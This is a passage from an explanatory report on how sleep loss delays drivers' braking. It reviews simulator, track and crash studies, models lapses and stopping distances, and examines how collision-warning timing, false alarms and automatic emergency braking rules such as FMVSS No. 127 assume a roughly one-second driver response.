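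Other researchers use delayed responses to decide who is drowsy. In *Calibration-Free EEG-based Driver Drowsiness Detection with Online Test-Time Adaptation*, Jang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained software to recognise drowsiness from scalp recordings of brain activity, using delayed responses in a lane-keeping task to label which recordings came from drowsy drivers. This is a reasonable way to label data, but it makes the data useless for measuring how late drowsy drivers respond. The drowsy group contains slow responses by definition, and a very sleepy driver who steers back promptly counts as alert. Studies that define drowsiness this way will always show a clean separation between alert and drowsy reaction times. A designer who took that separation at face value would conclude that drowsy drivers are reliably slow, but in the laboratory results many of their responses are nearly normal.

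Skorucak and colleagues avoided the problem by identifying microsleeps from brain and eye recordings, independently of how people drove. They studied 18 healthy adults, with an average age of 23, who stayed awake all night and drove in a simulator for up to an hour the next morning. The task was monotonous, with a road of white lines on a black screen, no traffic, and no instruction except to stay in the middle. The software counted as microsleeps episodes of 1 to 15 seconds in which brain activity resembled light sleep and the eyelids were at least 80% closed.

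The typical participant had a first microsleep after little more than a minute and first left the road after about ten minutes. The median microsleep lasted 3.4 seconds, and more than a third lasted less than 3 seconds. For the typical participant, microsleeps filled 5.6% of the drive, so a hazard would have had about a 1 in 18 chance of beginning during one if it began at a random moment. The software did not count lapses with the eyes open, which would raise that chance.

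These durations are the closest the simulator studies come to measuring how long a sleeping driver is unable to respond, but they leave out the worst cases because the researchers ended a session when the recordings showed sustained sleep or the car had been off the road for more than 15 seconds, and they analysed each drive only up to the first sustained sleep. A microsleep is also shorter than the delay it causes, because the driver still has to notice the hazard and move a foot after waking.

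### Why steering times cannot stand in for braking times

Most of the timed responses from drowsy drivers are steering responses, which don't directly measure braking delay. A driver in the lane-keeping task already has both hands on the wheel and needs only a small movement to correct the drift, whereas braking requires moving a foot from one pedal to another. Fonseca and colleagues' simulator had no working pedals. The drift also recurs every few seconds, so the participant is always expecting it.

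The number of possible responses matters too. Hick's law, a long-standing result in psychology, relates the time a person needs to decide to the number of options:

T = b log₂(n + 1)

Here n is the number of options and b is a constant that researchers estimate from data. T is b with one option and 2b with three. A driver whose car is drifting has one obvious correction to make, whereas a driver who comes upon an obstacle can brake, swerve left or swerve right.

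No fixed correction would turn a steering time into a braking time, because the difference between them varies with the situation, even among drivers who had no reason to be sleepy. In *Driver reaction times to familiar but unexpected events* (2008), Coley, Wesley and colleagues at TRL, a British transport research company, analysed several trials in the same simulator. When an overhead motorway gantry collapsed in front of the car, drivers took an average of 1.53 seconds to brake and 1.54 seconds to steer. When they came upon a stationary vehicle far ahead, they took 3.52 seconds to brake and 5.08 seconds to steer.

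Lowrie and Brownlow's participants also took longer to change lane than to brake, by more than a second when rested. Sleep loss slowed both responses by about the same proportion (29% for changing lane and 28% for braking), but it added 795 milliseconds to the lane change and 464 to braking. Using the lane-change figure as a braking delay would therefore overestimate the delay by about 70%.

Steering measurements remain useful as signs of impairment. Drivers must constantly make small corrections to stay in their lane, so a two-second lapse shows up on almost any stretch of road. The same lapse affects braking only if a hazard appears during it, so braking tests would need many hours to catch such lapses. However, steering measurements cannot show how much later drowsy drivers brake.

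### Experiments that found no slowing

Some studies have not found slower responses in sleepy drivers. In *The Effect of Sleep Deprivation on Driving Performance*, Bloomfield, Harder and Chihak (2009) kept 20 commercial drivers awake for a 20-hour session at the University of Minnesota. Each driver drove a 60-mile route in an advanced simulator four times, at roughly 9 a.m., 3 p.m., 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., taking about an hour each time. Their steering was markedly less stable in the 3 a.m. drive than in the morning or evening drives, but their stopping and their scores on two reaction tests did not get worse.

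For the stopping measure, the researchers recorded how far from two junctions with stop signs each driver lifted off the accelerator. The distance was 361 metres on the first drive and 433 metres on the fourth and last, so the drivers began to slow down earlier when they had been awake longest. Bloomfield and colleagues put this down to learning, because by then the participants knew where the junctions were.

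Learning probably explains some of the increase. But practice usually helps most early on, and the distance hardly changed over the first three drives (361, 376 and 374 metres) before jumping at 3 a.m. Drivers who knew they were tired may have left themselves more room. The design cannot separate the two explanations, because every participant did the drives in the same order on the same day, so experience of the route and time awake increased together.

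Other features also made it hard to detect a delay. Drivers can see a stop sign on a familiar route many seconds before they need to respond, so a lapse of two or three seconds would seldom matter. The drivers could also use caffeine and tobacco as they would at work, which made the test realistic but may have masked some of the effect of sleep loss. The researchers scored the PVT only on the fastest tenth of responses, which had slowed very little in the 88-hour laboratory experiment. This score could stay the same even if a driver was failing to respond for seconds at a time.

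The fatigue trial among the TRL experiments raises a similar doubt. Participants were told to flash the headlights when a red bar appeared on the screen. They took 1.12 seconds on average, compared with 1.30 seconds for drivers in another of the trials who braked for a vehicle slowing ahead. Coley and colleagues suggest that the times were short for a study of fatigue because participants knew what to expect, which removes much of the work of identifying the event and deciding what to do.

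In *The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance*, Shekari Soleimanloo, White and colleagues (2017) reviewed 16 studies of healthy drivers aged 16 to 26 and marked down those in which practice could have affected the results. The studies mostly measured how much the car wandered in its lane and how often it crossed a line, and half of them showed significant impairment after sleep loss. Results for speed and crashes after a full night without sleep were inconsistent. The reviewers rated the evidence on lane-keeping as low quality and the evidence on speed and crashes as very low quality.

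They also describe an earlier review that found most studies reported an average across drivers and largely ignored individual differences. In a small group, an average can hide a few drivers who lapse badly among others who cope. Results would then be inconsistent across studies even if sleep loss had the same uneven effect in each one.

A null result can therefore mean that sleepy drivers respond normally to an event they expect and can see well in advance. This is useful to brake designers because it fits the laboratory evidence that a drowsy person can produce many good responses. However, it does not show how drowsy drivers respond to unexpected events, which automatic brakes exist to handle.

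### Real roads and test tracks

People drive differently in a simulator because they know they are in no danger. Coley and colleagues cite a report in which simulator drivers corrected lane errors with large, rapid steering movements that could have made a real car lose control. Sleepiness may also affect people differently in a simulator. Lowrie and Brownlow note that performance deteriorates sooner there than on the road, most likely because simulated driving is more monotonous. Some people who drive a simulator while sleepy would also not drive on the road in that state. Around the time of the 3 a.m. drive in Minnesota, some of the drivers said they felt too tired to have driven a real vehicle.

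It is hard to surprise drivers safely on real roads. Researchers have done it with people who had no reason to be sleepy. In a 1993 study described by Coley and colleagues, Lerner had a large barrel rolled in front of unsuspecting drivers, who took an average of 1.5 seconds to brake. Others "trapped" motorists between two research cars, lit the front car's brake lights and timed their responses from the car behind. Researchers gave up trapping because it was dangerous and the motorists had not consented. Surprising someone who had been awake all night would be even more dangerous, so experiments with sleepy drivers in real cars have mostly measured something other than emergency braking.

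*Fatigue, sleep restriction, and performance in automobile drivers* (2003) describes an experiment on an open French motorway. Ten men with an average age of 22 drove 1,000 kilometres twice, once after 8.5 hours of sleep and once after 2 hours. They also spent a day in a laboratory after a normal night's sleep, for comparison. They did a simple reaction test every two hours. After the short night, some of the men were 650 milliseconds slower than they had been in the laboratory. Their reaction times also varied with the time of day, which did not happen after a full night's sleep.

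The 650-millisecond delay comes from a reaction test. The researchers converted it into 23 metres of extra braking distance at 75 miles per hour, which assumes that drivers would brake late by the same amount. The delay in braking could be longer, because the hazard is unexpected and the driver has to move a foot, or shorter, because a motorway is more stimulating than a reaction test. Only some of the ten men were slowed this much, so the average across all of them would be lower. The men's predictions of their own performance matched their reaction times in the laboratory but not on the road, so they could not have reliably told when their reactions had slowed while driving.

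In *Stationary gaze entropy predicts lane departure events in sleep-deprived drivers* (2018), Shiferaw, Downey and colleagues had nine people drive an instrumented car on a closed track for up to two hours, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night awake. After the night awake, the drivers left their lane 3.79 times as often. With so few drivers, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 5.9.

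Before each drive the participants also took a button-press test. Their average reaction time was 225 milliseconds when rested and 280 after a night without sleep, an increase of about 24%. Lane departures almost quadrupled, though a 55-millisecond delay would not be expected to make a car leave its lane. The average on a short test before a drive is therefore probably a poor guide to how someone will drive an hour later, after staring at the same road, when lapses have become longer and more frequent.

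Eye-tracking cameras showed that sleep-deprived drivers held their gaze on fewer points per minute (61 instead of 77) and scattered their glances more widely and less predictably. A driver who samples the road less often is more likely to miss the moment when the car in front begins to brake, even with open eyes.

The clearest evidence that sleepy drivers sometimes fail to act comes from track tests in which a second person could brake. In *High risk of near-crash driving events following night-shift work*, Lee, Howard and colleagues (2016) tested 16 night-shift workers aged 19 to 65 on a closed track in Massachusetts. Each drove twice for two hours, at about the same time of day, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night shift. Before the post-shift drive, they had slept less than half an hour on average. They had been awake for only about 13 hours, as long as many people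 have been by early evening, but they had worked through the night.

Cai, Manousakis and colleagues (2021), in *On-road driving impairment following sleep deprivation differs according to age*, ran a similar experiment with a driving instructor in the car. Their 33 participants drove once after a normal night's sleep and once after 29 hours awake. In both experiments, the supervisor braked when a crash seemed imminent and ended the drive if the participant could no longer control the car safely.

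| Group after sleep loss | Drives | Drives in which the supervisor had to brake | Drives that ended early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night-shift workers aged 19–65 (Lee and colleagues) | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Drivers aged 21–33, 29 hours awake (Cai and colleagues) | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Drivers aged 50–65, 29 hours awake (Cai and colleagues) | 17 | 3 | 3 |

In total, a supervisor had to brake in 19 of 49 drives (39%) after sleep loss. When the same people had slept normally, no supervisor had to brake and no drive ended early. This difference appeared in two separate experiments and is far larger than any in the reaction-time data.

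Each intervention means that the driver had not acted by the time the supervisor thought action was urgent. Some of these drivers might still have braked, since a careful supervisor does not wait to find out and may step in sooner if the participant looks sleepy. The near-crashes also arose from the participants' own driving, so many of them may have involved a car leaving its lane with no obstacle ahead.

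After a night without sleep, the younger drivers needed the instructor to brake in 10 of 16 drives and the older drivers in 3 of 17, although both groups rated themselves about equally sleepy. The younger drivers also had more and longer eye closures. The older drivers left their lane 3.5 times as often as when rested, but their eyelids showed little sign of sleep. Cai and colleagues suspect that inattention or distraction, rather than sleep itself, explains the older group's errors. If so, older drivers' late responses may come mostly from lapses with their eyes open, which an eyelid-tracking camera would have trouble recognising.

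Supervision protects the participants, but it can prevent researchers from measuring a driver's full delay. If a sleepy driver would have braked after four seconds but the instructor brakes after two, researchers learn only that the driver's time exceeds two seconds. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If researchers leave censored responses out of an average, or use the instructor's time instead of the driver's, the average will be too low, especially for the drivers with the longest delays.

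Ending a drive early loses more than single responses, because sleepy people get worse as they drive. In the shift-work experiment, every emergency intervention came at least 45 minutes into the drive. Microsleeps of more than three seconds were ten times as frequent after the first half hour, rising from 0.13 to 1.31 per hour across all the drives. After the sleepless night, Shiferaw and colleagues' nine drivers left their lanes about 7% more often with every five minutes of driving. Six of the nine stopped early, which cut the average drive from 120 minutes to 77 and probably removed the worst part.

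### Recordings of ordinary driving and crash records

In a naturalistic study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to volunteers' own cars and record months of normal driving, with no supervisor to interrupt. The crash figures that Macek cites for drowsy drivers come from the largest such study in the United States. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy Driving Crashes* (2018) explains how researchers arrived at them.

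The researchers set aside 628 minor tyre strikes, which left 905 crashes. They dropped another 204, mostly because glare, dark sunglasses or poor video hid the driver's eyes, and watched the footage from the remaining 701. They could measure PERCLOS over the full three minutes before impact for 589 of these crashes, but over only one minute for the other 112, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. Automotive Fleet's *Drowsy Driving a Factor in Nearly 10% of Crashes* (2018), a trade magazine article on the study, reports that 56 of the 589 drivers (9.5%) were drowsy. The share was between 10.6% and 10.8% in crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or did significant damage.

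With 56 drowsy drivers, the margin of sampling error is about two and a half percentage points either way. The method also misses lapses with the eyes open, because it relies on closed eyelids. Drivers under 25 were involved in 54.4% of the crashes, and the track experiments suggest that younger drivers are more prone to fall asleep at the wheel, so the share among all drivers may be lower.

In official statistics, only 1% to 2% of crashes involve drowsiness. But Automotive Fleet reported in 2014 that the AAA Foundation's estimates for 2009 to 2013 were 21% of fatal crashes, 13% of crashes that sent someone to hospital and 7% of those that led to treatment for an injury. The share also rises with severity in the video study, though more weakly. One explanation is that a sleeping driver does nothing to slow the car before impact, but drowsy driving is also more common at night and on fast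 roads, where crashes are more severe for other reasons.

None of these figures includes how late the drivers braked. To calculate a reaction time, an investigator needs to know when the hazard became visible and when the driver pressed the brake. Skid marks may show where hard braking began, but not when the driver could first have seen the danger. A driver who survives a crash after a microsleep may not remember the seconds before impact.

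The share of drowsy drivers who never brake is even harder to establish from crashes. If investigators treat a lack of braking as a sign that the driver was asleep, few of the drivers they classify as asleep will have braked, regardless of how drowsy drivers generally respond. Crash records also leave out drivers who reacted in time to avoid a crash. If 100 drowsy drivers each came upon a stopped car, and 90 braked in time, 6 braked too late and 4 never braked, the crash records would contain only 10 of them. Of those 10, 40% never braked, compared with 4% of the original group.

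Naturalistic recordings could solve this problem because they capture near-crashes as well as crashes and log both the car's movements and the driver's face. But relevant cases are scarce. Markkula and colleagues set aside only 13 events with possibly drowsy drivers from their recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

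## How much distance does a late response cost, and why does the average mislead?

At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 metres for every second its driver delays braking. A sleepless night added almost half a second to young drivers' average braking time in a simulator, which at this speed adds about 14 metres to the distance travelled. The same average can come from a driver who is always slightly late or from one who is usually on time but occasionally very late, and these drivers' crashes are very different.

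### From reaction time to impact speed

A car at speed v covers a distance vt while its driver reacts for a time t. Braking at a constant rate a then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the total is

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

*Sight Distance*, part of the Texas Department of Transportation's design guidance, gives the same formula in feet and miles per hour as 1.47Vt + 1.075V²/a, where 1.47 converts miles per hour to feet per second.

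A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared covers 64 metres while braking, whoever is driving. Before braking begins, it covers another 50 metres if the driver reacts in 1.67 seconds, the rested average that Lowrie and Brownlow measured, for a total of 114 metres. At the sleep-deprived average of 2.13 seconds, the total is 128 metres.

Suppose a stationary car blocks the lane 114 metres ahead, just far enough away for the average rested driver to stop in time. A driver who responds later reaches it while still needing some distance s to stop. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres at deceleration a, so the driver hits the stationary car at √(2as).

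| Driver | Reaction time (s) | Distance before braking (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Impact speed with 114 m available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested average | 1.67 | 50 | 114 | Stops in time |
| Average after alcohol | 1.76 | 53 | 117 | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| Average after 24 hours awake | 2.13 | 64 | 128 | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |
| Two standard deviations above the sleep-deprived average | 3.46 | 104 | 168 | 27.5 m/s (99 km/h) |
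| Any driver slower than 3.8 seconds | over 3.8 | over 114 | over 179 | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |

A car that is 14 metres short of its stopping distance hits the obstacle at 50 km/h, because braking takes off much less speed in the first few metres than in the last few. The driver who takes 3.46 seconds has only 10 metres left for braking, and the car hits with 84% of its original energy. A driver who takes more than 3.8 seconds does not brake before impact, so delays of 5 and 15 seconds lead to the same crash.

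The figure of 3.46 seconds, two standard deviations above the mean, is only an illustration. If the data followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of drivers would be slower than that. But Lowrie and Brownlow describe their data as skewed and used statistical tests that do not assume a bell curve. A skewed curve with the same mean and standard deviation could put about 4% of drivers beyond that point. The standard deviation also describes differences between drivers' averages, so a single response could be much later.

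Allowing more time for drivers to react helps, but it doesn't prevent every collision. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) notes that the 2.5 seconds used in road design exceeds the reaction time of the 90th-percentile driver. In the example, allowing 2.5 seconds requires 139 metres of clear road. Over that distance, the driver who takes 3.46 seconds would still hit the obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h).

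If the vehicle ahead is moving and then brakes, the driver behind needs less room. When both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel and the following driver needs only a gap of vt. Someone following 2 seconds behind therefore has up to 2 seconds to react. That gap gives little protection to drivers who are falling asleep, because many lapses last longer than 2 seconds.

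### Two drivers with the same average

Suppose two drivers both have an average reaction time of 2.13 seconds. One always takes 2.13 seconds, while the other takes 1.67 seconds nine times out of ten and 6.3 seconds the tenth time. If both repeatedly come upon a stationary car 114 metres ahead, the consistent driver hits it at 50 km/h every time. The erratic driver stops in time on nine occasions out of ten and hits it at 108 km/h on the tenth.

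An extra 14 metres of clear road would prevent all of the consistent driver's crashes but none of the erratic driver's, because the erratic driver travels 189 metres before braking on the bad occasion. So the average alone does not show whether a slightly earlier warning would help.

*Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* describes the ex-Gaussian distribution, which treats each reaction time as the sum of a normally distributed part, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and an exponentially distributed part with mean τ. The overall mean is μ + τ and the variance is σ² + τ². Adding half a second to either μ or τ raises the mean by half a second, but the increase in μ delays every response equally, while the increase in τ mainly delays the slow ones.

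Suppose a rested driver has μ = 1.20, σ = 0.20 and τ = 0.47, which gives a mean of 1.67 seconds. The slowest 1% of responses take longer than 3.4 seconds. If the mean rises to 2.13 seconds entirely because μ increases, the slowest 1% take longer than 3.9 seconds. If it rises to 2.13 seconds entirely because τ increases, they take longer than 5.5 seconds.

Even a stretched tail may not describe a driver who is briefly asleep. A simple alternative is to treat drowsy driving as a mixture of two states. Most of the time the driver responds in an ordinary way, and for a share p of the time the driver is in a lapse. The chance that a hazard leads to a crash is then a weighted sum:

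P(crash) = (1 − p) × P(crash, if responding normally) + p × P(crash, if in a lapse)

Here p is the share of time spent in lapses, not the share of responses that are late. The model assumes a sharp boundary between the two states, although in laboratory tests responses also slow somewhat between lapses. The first term should include that slowing. The second term depends on how much of the lapse remains when the hazard appears.

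### Why a hazard is likely to fall in a long lapse

Suppose that 90% of lapses last 1 second and 10% last 10 seconds, so the mean is 1.9 seconds. If a hazard appears at a random moment during a lapse, the lapse will continue for another 2.9 seconds on average, about three times the 0.95 seconds you would get by halving the mean. This is because the 10-second lapses make up just over half of all lapse time, so a hazard is more likely to appear during one of them than during a 1-second lapse.

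Ten typical lapses, nine of 1 second and one of 10 seconds, add up to 19 seconds. The long lapse takes up 10 of those seconds, so a hazard that begins at a random moment during a lapse has a 53% chance of falling in the long one. On average, the long lapse then has 5 seconds left, compared with half a second for a short one. Weighted by the chance of each, the average time left is 2.9 seconds.

The general formula works the same way. The chance of landing in a lapse of length L is proportional to L, and the average time remaining is then L/2. Averaging over all lapses gives

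expected remaining time = E[L²] / (2E[L])

where E[L] is the mean length of a lapse and E[L²] is the mean of the squared lengths. In the example, E[L²] is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, and dividing by 3.8 gives 2.9 seconds. The formula also equals half the mean plus the variance divided by twice the mean, so variability lengthens the expected wait even if the average lapse stays the same.

Mathematicians call this the waiting-time paradox, or bus paradox, because it also explains why passengers who arrive at random often wait longer than they expect. *Waiting-time paradox in 1922* (Masuda and Hiraoka, 2020) translates an essay by the physicist Torahiko Terada, who timed trams near a Tokyo station one June evening. The 20 southbound trams on his list passed 100 seconds apart on average, which would mean an average wait of 50 seconds if they were evenly spaced. But they came in bunches with long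 gaps between them, and the formula gives an average wait of about 75 seconds for his times.

Squaring the lengths makes the result very sensitive to the longest lapses, which laboratory tests often cut short. If a laboratory sounded an alarm after 5 seconds, as some versions of the button-press test do, it would record the 10-second lapses as 5-second ones, and the expected remaining time would appear to be 1.2 seconds instead of 2.9. Masuda and Hiraoka show that when very long intervals are common enough, the expected wait can be infinite even though the average interval is finite. Real lapses do end, but often too late to help a driver who has only a few seconds to respond.

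For ordinary responses in the mixture, *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* uses a curve from earlier research on surprised drivers. The curve is lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the reaction times follow a bell curve. Its median is about 1.2 seconds, its mean is 1.3 seconds, and 1% of responses take longer than 3.3 seconds.

Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second is 163 metres from a hazard, which leaves 3.3 seconds to react. A driver responding normally then has a 1% chance of crashing. A driver in a lapse who needs 1.3 seconds to react after it ends will crash if more than 2 seconds of the lapse remain. With the lapse lengths above, the chance of that is 53% × 80%, or about 42%.

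In the simulator study by Skorucak and colleagues, microsleeps filled 5.6% of the drive for the typical participant after a night awake. Using that share for p gives a total risk of 0.944 × 1% + 0.056 × 42%, or about 3.3%. Lapses fill less than 6% of the time but cause roughly 70% of the crashes. The lapse lengths are invented, so the result only illustrates the calculation and does not estimate real crash risk.

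The driver's average reaction time would barely reflect this, because it rises by only 0.16 seconds, from 1.31 to 1.47. If every response became 0.16 seconds slower, the crash risk would rise from 1% to about 1.3%, but in the mixture it more than triples.

One more second to react reduces the risk from 1% to about 0.2% for a driver responding normally, but only from 42% to 37% for a driver in a lapse.

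The calculation assumes that hazards and lapses occur independently. This may overstate the risk on a quiet road, because drivers may lapse most where there is little to hit. It may also understate the risk, since a lapse can create the hazard, for instance when a driver doesn't notice that the gap to the car ahead is closing.

### How early a warning must sound

Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives the formula introduced earlier for the time to collision at which a warning must sound:

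warning time = t + v/(2a)

In the example, v/(2a) is 2.1 seconds, so a warning designed for a driver who reacts in 1.0 second can wait until 3.1 seconds before impact. To protect a driver who takes 3.46 seconds to react, it must sound 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 168 metres away.

A car that brakes itself doesn't have to allow for a driver's reaction time. At 30 metres per second, if it brakes at 9 metres per second squared, close to the limit on a dry road, it can wait until 1.7 seconds before impact, or 50 metres away, ignoring its own short delay. On a slippery road where it could manage only 5 metres per second squared, it would have to start braking 3 seconds before impact.

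The assumption that drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared is probably optimistic. McLaughlin, Hankey and colleagues (2009), in *Development of an FCW Algorithm Evaluation Methodology*, analysed 70 near-crashes recorded in volunteers' cars. The drivers' peak braking averaged about 7 metres per second squared (0.72 g), but their mean braking over the whole manoeuvre was only 3.7 (0.38 g), though some may not have needed to brake harder. Still, if drivers average 0.5 g, the warning for someone who reacts in 3.46 seconds has to sound 6.5 seconds before impact.

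Between 5.6 and 1.7 seconds before impact, the car travels 118 metres. During that time an alert driver may brake without help, the car ahead may turn off or speed up, or either driver may change lane. If any of these happens, a system that has already warned the driver will have done so unnecessarily. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* makes the same point about alerts generally, that an earlier alert leaves more time for the threat to disappear.

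### How many warnings are unnecessary?

*A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* quantifies part of this trade-off for a hypothetical system that warns whenever the time left for reacting falls below a threshold. It counts a warning as unnecessary if the driver would have reacted in time without it, and assumes that the time left is spread evenly between zero and the threshold. Its formula and its curve for surprised drivers give the following figures for the 30-metre-per-second example.

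| Assumed reaction time (s) | Time to collision at the warning (s) | Drivers slower than assumed | Warnings the driver did not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.1 | 65% | 8% |
| 2.5 | 4.6 | 4.5% | 49% |
| 3.46 | 5.6 | 0.7% | 62% |
| 10 | 12.1 | Almost none | 87% |

Raising the setting from 1.0 to 2.5 seconds protects most of the drivers whom the 1.0-second setting misses. Each second beyond that protects few more drivers who are responding normally, while unnecessary warnings keep increasing. A 10-second setting would suit a driver in a long lapse, but the car would have to warn about obstacles 364 metres away.

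These percentages cover only cases in which a driver who did nothing would crash. They don't include warnings about hazards that would have cleared by themselves. Quick drivers get the most unnecessary warnings.

The paper proposes estimating each driver's reaction times and adjusting the threshold to match. In a simulation, this cut false alarms by more than 40%, but the benefit shrank as the estimates became less accurate. The method had not been tried on repeated measurements from real drivers. Drowsiness would make the estimates harder, since reaction times recorded on the morning commute may be a poor guide to the same driver's reaction times at 3 a.m.

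McLaughlin and colleagues tested the trade-off by running three warning algorithms on recordings of 13 rear-end crashes and 70 near-crashes in real traffic, to find when each would have sounded. They then compared the time left after each warning before hard braking became necessary with a distribution of human reaction times, to estimate what share of drivers could have stopped.

With braking at 0.5 g, two of the algorithms would have given 47% and 56% of drivers enough time, but they would have issued 83 and 87 warnings per 100 miles. The third, developed for the US road safety agency NHTSA, would have issued about 8 warnings per 100 miles but helped only 25% to 30% of drivers, depending on the warning level. Even this one would give a person who drives 10,000 miles a year about 800 warnings, which the researchers thought was probably still too many.

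The alarm counts come from only three trips, and none of the algorithms was a production system. The NHTSA algorithm's alarm count is also for a low-sensitivity setting, while its estimated benefit is for a high-sensitivity one, so a driver might not have gotten both from the same setting.

Both estimates depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions about human reactions. *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance*, a dissertation that applied the method to the same numbers of crashes and near-crashes, found that the results were most sensitive to the assumed reaction times and braking levels. In a selected set of events, drivers began braking after 0.7 seconds on average, but in 10 of the 13 crashes there was no sign of braking. Crash records over-represent such drivers, and many in these events had been looking away rather than falling asleep. Even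 so, a system based on the 0.7-second average would have been designed for drivers who were already responding.

### What false alarms do to drivers

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that alarm designers usually set thresholds very low to miss as few dangerous events as possible, and that most of the resulting alarms are false. People may then trust the system less and respond more slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

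Two experiments by Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, suggest that drivers tolerate badly timed warnings better than false ones. In the first, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam clips, each containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side it was on. A series of beeps made them faster even when it came 100 milliseconds after the hazard began. Beeps half a second before the hazard sped up responses most, by about 400 milliseconds.

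In the second experiment, half the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false. The 48 participants now detected hazards no faster with beeps than without them. This was true whether the beeps were right 80% or 50% of the time.

The false alarms may not be the whole explanation, because the second experiment also made hazards less common and changed the participants' task. Participants were already finding most hazards without help, which left little room to improve, and they heard at least 20 false alarms in a session. Song and Wolfe point out that in some simulator studies with eight or fewer false alarms, drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In others, drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than a fifth of the warnings were false.

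Weibull, Lidestam and Prytz (2023), in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, studied the effect of false alarms in a driving simulator with 110 participants. Some received a warning 15 seconds before an ambulance or police car was due to overtake, and the researchers measured how long they took to move out of its way. On the third occasion, drivers who had received only true warnings took 14.2 seconds, while those who had received at least one false alarm took 18.3 seconds. Two false alarms seemed to slow drivers more than one, but the difference could have been due to chance.

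Practice may explain part of the four-second gap. Drivers moved over faster each time they met an emergency vehicle, including drivers who never received a warning. No vehicle came after a false alarm, so the drivers who had received one had also practised less. The experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from lost trust.

The rate of false alarms probably matters more than whether any occur. Weibull and colleagues describe an earlier study in which collision warnings were false up to 31%, 31% to 60%, or more than 60% of the time. Only the highest rate changed how young drivers behaved, and it did not affect drivers over 60. A study of everyday driving likewise found no significant change when warnings were right 60% to 95% of the time. If a warning counted as right only when a crash was about to happen, warnings that sound several times every 100 miles would be right far less than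 60% of the time. But drivers may accept a warning as reasonable if the car ahead really was braking.

Warning systems retain some value despite false alarms. Song and Wolfe cite analyses of police crash reports in which cars with forward collision warning had fewer crashes. They also cite a road study in which drivers with the system responded faster when the gap ahead became short, but tended to follow more closely, which offsets some of the time they gained.

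False warnings seldom cause sudden braking. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of participants lifted off the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6% braked. An automatic system would brake on every false alarm, possibly with traffic close behind, so it needs stronger evidence than a warning system before it acts. It can wait for that evidence because it does not have to leave time for a driver to react.

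## What human response do today's braking rules and systems assume?

The main rules on automatic emergency braking (AEB) assume that drivers respond in about a second. In some tests under the US standard, a robot presses the brake 1.0 second after the warning. The United Nations regulation requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking in faster crashes. Both rules also require a car to avoid a stationary vehicle when nobody brakes, but only from speeds up to 80 km/h in the US tests and 40 km/h under the UN regulation. At motorway speeds above these limits, protection for a sleeping driver depends on how far the carmaker has gone beyond the rules.

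### The one-second driver in the US standard

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in 2024 for cars and other light vehicles. The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB) that work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h behind another vehicle, and between 10 and 73 km/h when a pedestrian is ahead. The warning combines a red symbol near the driver's line of sight with a sound that pulses 6 to 12 times a second, 15 to 30 decibels above the noise in the car.

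NHTSA checks compliance on a test track, where the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. In some runs nobody presses the brake, and in others a robot does.

| Vehicle ahead | Test car's speed, nobody brakes (km/h) | Test car's speed, robot brakes (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 10–80 | 70–100 |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 | 70–100 |
| Starts at the same speed, 12–40 m ahead, then brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 | 50 or 80 |

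The robot begins to press the brake pedal 1.0 second after the warning starts, give or take 0.1 second. It presses hard enough to slow the car at an average of 0.4 g (3.9 metres per second squared), less than half of what good brakes can do on a dry road, and the car has to supply the rest of the braking.

The one-second delay is close to an average. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), the proposal that preceded the standard, cites earlier agency research in which drivers took an average of 1.04 seconds to begin braking for an unexpected obstacle and 0.8 seconds for one they anticipated. The gentle press is based on data from recorders in cars that had rear-end crashes, which showed drivers braking at 0.383 g, and on other research that found women and older drivers press the pedal less hard than young men.

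A suppliers' group pointed out that Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, treats 1.2 seconds as a typical response to a warning. NHTSA replied in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, its explanation of the final rule, that it had no data showing 1.2 seconds to be more appropriate. The difference between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds matters for drivers who are awake. On the curve for surprised drivers in the previous section, about 65% take longer than 1.0 second and about 49% take longer than 1.2. A driver in a lapse of several seconds takes longer than both.

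NHTSA gives two reasons for including the robot. Some drivers respond to the warning but brake too gently, and the car has to add force. Others press the pedal very late, and the press must not cancel the automatic braking. Preventing that cancellation helps a drowsy driver who wakes at the last moment and taps the brake. The tests apply the press at only one moment, but a driver who wakes may press at any time.

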